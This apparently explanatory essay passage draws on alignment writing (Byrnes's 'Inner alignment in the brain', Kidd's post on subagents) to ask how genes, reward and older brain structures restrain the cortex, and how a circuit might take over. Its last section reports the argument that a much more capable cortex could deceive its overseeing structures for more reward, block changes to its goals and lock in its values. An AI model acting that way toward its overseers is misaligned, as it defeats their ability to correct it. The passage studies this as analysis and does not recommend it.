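Genes can also spread at the body's expense. Some wild mice carry an unusual stretch of chromosome 17 called the *t* haplotype. A male normally passes each copy of a chromosome to half his offspring, but a male with one *t* haplotype can pass it to 90% or more. Suppose an ordinary male has 100 offspring and passes a particular copy to 50 of them. A carrier with only 60 offspring still passes the *t* haplotype to 54. Inheritance through males can therefore favour it even if it reduces their offspring by 40%.

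Such elements are fairly uncommon, partly because the rest of the genome loses when they harm the body. Mutations elsewhere in the genome that suppress them can therefore spread. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament whose members unite against any one of them that hurts the others.

A related conflict may affect the brain. People inherit a copy of most genes from each parent, but for perhaps a hundred genes, only the copy from one particular parent is active in some tissues. The biologist David Haig attributes this to a conflict between the mother's and father's genes over the mother's resources. Her other children may have different fathers, so a child who takes more than its share reduces the spread of the father's genes less than the mother's.

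In 1996 Barry Keverne, Azim Surani and colleagues made mice containing both normal cells and cells whose genes all came from one parent. Cells with only maternal genes accumulated in the cortex and striatum, and cells with only paternal genes accumulated in the hypothalamus and nearby areas. This pattern resembles Byrnes's division between a learning system and an older system that steers it. But it doesn't show that these areas are in conflict, since a region might depend more on genes from one parent for unrelated reasons.

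### How learning and reward restrain circuits

Learned goals need restraints that work within a lifetime. According to *Inner alignment in the brain*, the cortex keeps models that agree with each other, predict reward and haven't repeatedly been wrong. A circuit that falsely signalled tigers would therefore lose influence as its signals contradicted what other circuits had learned.

This restraint is incomplete, because a circuit can also make its predictions accurate by causing what it predicts. Someone who predicts that nobody will talk to her at a party may stand in a corner all evening and so make the prediction come true. Byrnes explains ordinary movement in much the same way, as does the theory of active inference.

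However, learning to predict doesn't favour circuits that control events over circuits that only expect them. If a friend is about to lift your limp arm, you can predict the movement without trying to make it. Byrnes originally thought that prediction alone could teach the cortex to trigger stress hormones when a spider appeared. He gave up the idea because the cortex could predict the hormones just as well by expecting the midbrain to trigger them. On this account, the cortex needs something more than prediction, such as reward, to take control of what it can already predict.

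Evolved circuits decide much of what earns that reward. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the steering system in Byrnes's theory as mostly hardwired. In later notes on "Inner alignment in the brain", Byrnes says that the cortex can only recommend hormone changes to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which may or may not make them. Conscious control of breathing is limited in a similar way. People can hold their breath on purpose, but they can't normally suffocate themselves by doing so, because either the urge to breathe becomes too strong or they pass out and the brainstem restarts their breathing.

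The control of reward is also incomplete. As with expanding blobs, the genome can't specify which cortical neurons will come to represent an idea such as debt, so the older structures have to rely on indirect signs of what someone is thinking about, such as changes in hormones or facial expression. A harmful goal that produced no distinctive signs could presumably go uncorrected for years.

### Is a mind made of agents?

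These restraints would matter most if a brain contained many small agents. In *Selection processes for subagents*, Ryan Kidd lists five pressures that might produce such agents in brains or artificial networks. He excludes agents that a mesa-optimiser creates to delegate work.

| Pressure | How it might produce subagents |
|---|---|
| Speed | An animal prepares to fight and to flee at the same time, then uses whichever plan suits the predator |
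| Simplicity | Several small circuits, each with its own goal, are easier to find than one large circuit that serves them all |
| Social life | An animal models other agents to predict them, and those models start to influence its own choices |
| Changing demands | Separate systems for finding food and avoiding predators evolve because the need for each varies independently |
| Internal criticism | A system performs better if one part looks for flaws in another part's proposals |

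These histories are possible, but they aren't evidence that subagents exist. Kidd says it isn't settled whether the human brain has subagents, and that the concept may not describe a real division. Some of his examples also leave little room for conflict. If information about the predator determines whether to fight or flee, neither circuit can gain control by making itself more powerful.

Kidd also draws on John Wentworth's argument that some preferences are easier to explain with a committee than with a single agent. Suppose one committee member cares only about pay, another cares only about free time, and either can veto a change of job.

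| Job | Pay | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 5 | 3 |
| Library | 3 | 5 |
| Office after a raise | 6 | 3 |

The committee won't move from the office to the library, because pay would fall, or from the library to the office, because free time would fall. If it valued the two jobs equally, a raise at the office should be enough to tempt it away from the library, but the member who values free time would still veto the move. The committee's choice depends on where it starts, though a person might also stay in either job just because moving is a nuisance. Vetoes would also protect well against takeovers, since each member could block any change that made it worse off.

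A more ambitious view treats human values as a bargain among many self-preserving optimisers in the brain. On this view, no circuit takes over because each depends on the others, and the person's values are the resulting compromise. Even supporters admit that the circuits are hard to identify. Only a small fraction of the brain's neurons respond to any particular input, and the active combination keeps changing. One of these optimisers, or "subagents", might then be a group of similar combinations that tends to recur, with no fixed boundary. This makes it difficult to tell which circuits are part of the bargain, let alone which might take over.

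Critics object that a group of agents is a poor model of a single mind. Most of the brain's specialised parts don't behave like agents, and calling them agents rarely helps to predict what they will do. Critics also say the idea appeals more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists.

Feeling torn doesn't require several agents either. A comment on Kidd's post points out that nobody can hold a complete future in mind, so people judge a future by the aspects they are considering. Someone thinking about moving abroad may feel excited when she imagines the new job and miserable when she imagines leaving her friends. A single planner with limited attention would feel this conflict, although it is natural to describe it as one part of her wanting to go and another wanting to stay.

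The critics' view seems more plausible for now, because no test has yet distinguished the supposed subagents from a single planner. Bargaining between circuits would become a better explanation if researchers could change one circuit's apparent goal and see other circuits adjust their demands in response.

### If the cortex became too strong

If the older structures do restrain the cortex, it may be only because the cortex isn't capable enough to get round them. In a reply to "Inner alignment in the brain", one reader objected that the arrangement wouldn't survive a large change in relative strength, because a much more capable cortex could deceive the older structures to get more reward or to prevent them from changing its goals. Byrnes agreed, and expected that without careful effort to prevent it, such a cortex would eventually lock in whatever values it had at the time.

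Medicine has already given people some of this ability without any change in brain size. Some people with opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids, because they don't want to start using them again. They are acting on learned goals to weaken a reward signal that might overturn those goals.

More direct access to reward can have the opposite result. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode implanted in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. Although she controlled it herself, she came to use it all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. The case shows how much ordinary behaviour depends on people being unable to stimulate their reward systems directly, though it wasn't a takeover by a part of the brain with its own goal.

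Relative size alone doesn't seem to determine whether one part of the brain can take over the whole. The hypothalamus, which helps regulate hunger, weighs about four grams, roughly 0.3% of the brain, and people still get hungry even though their cortex is far larger.
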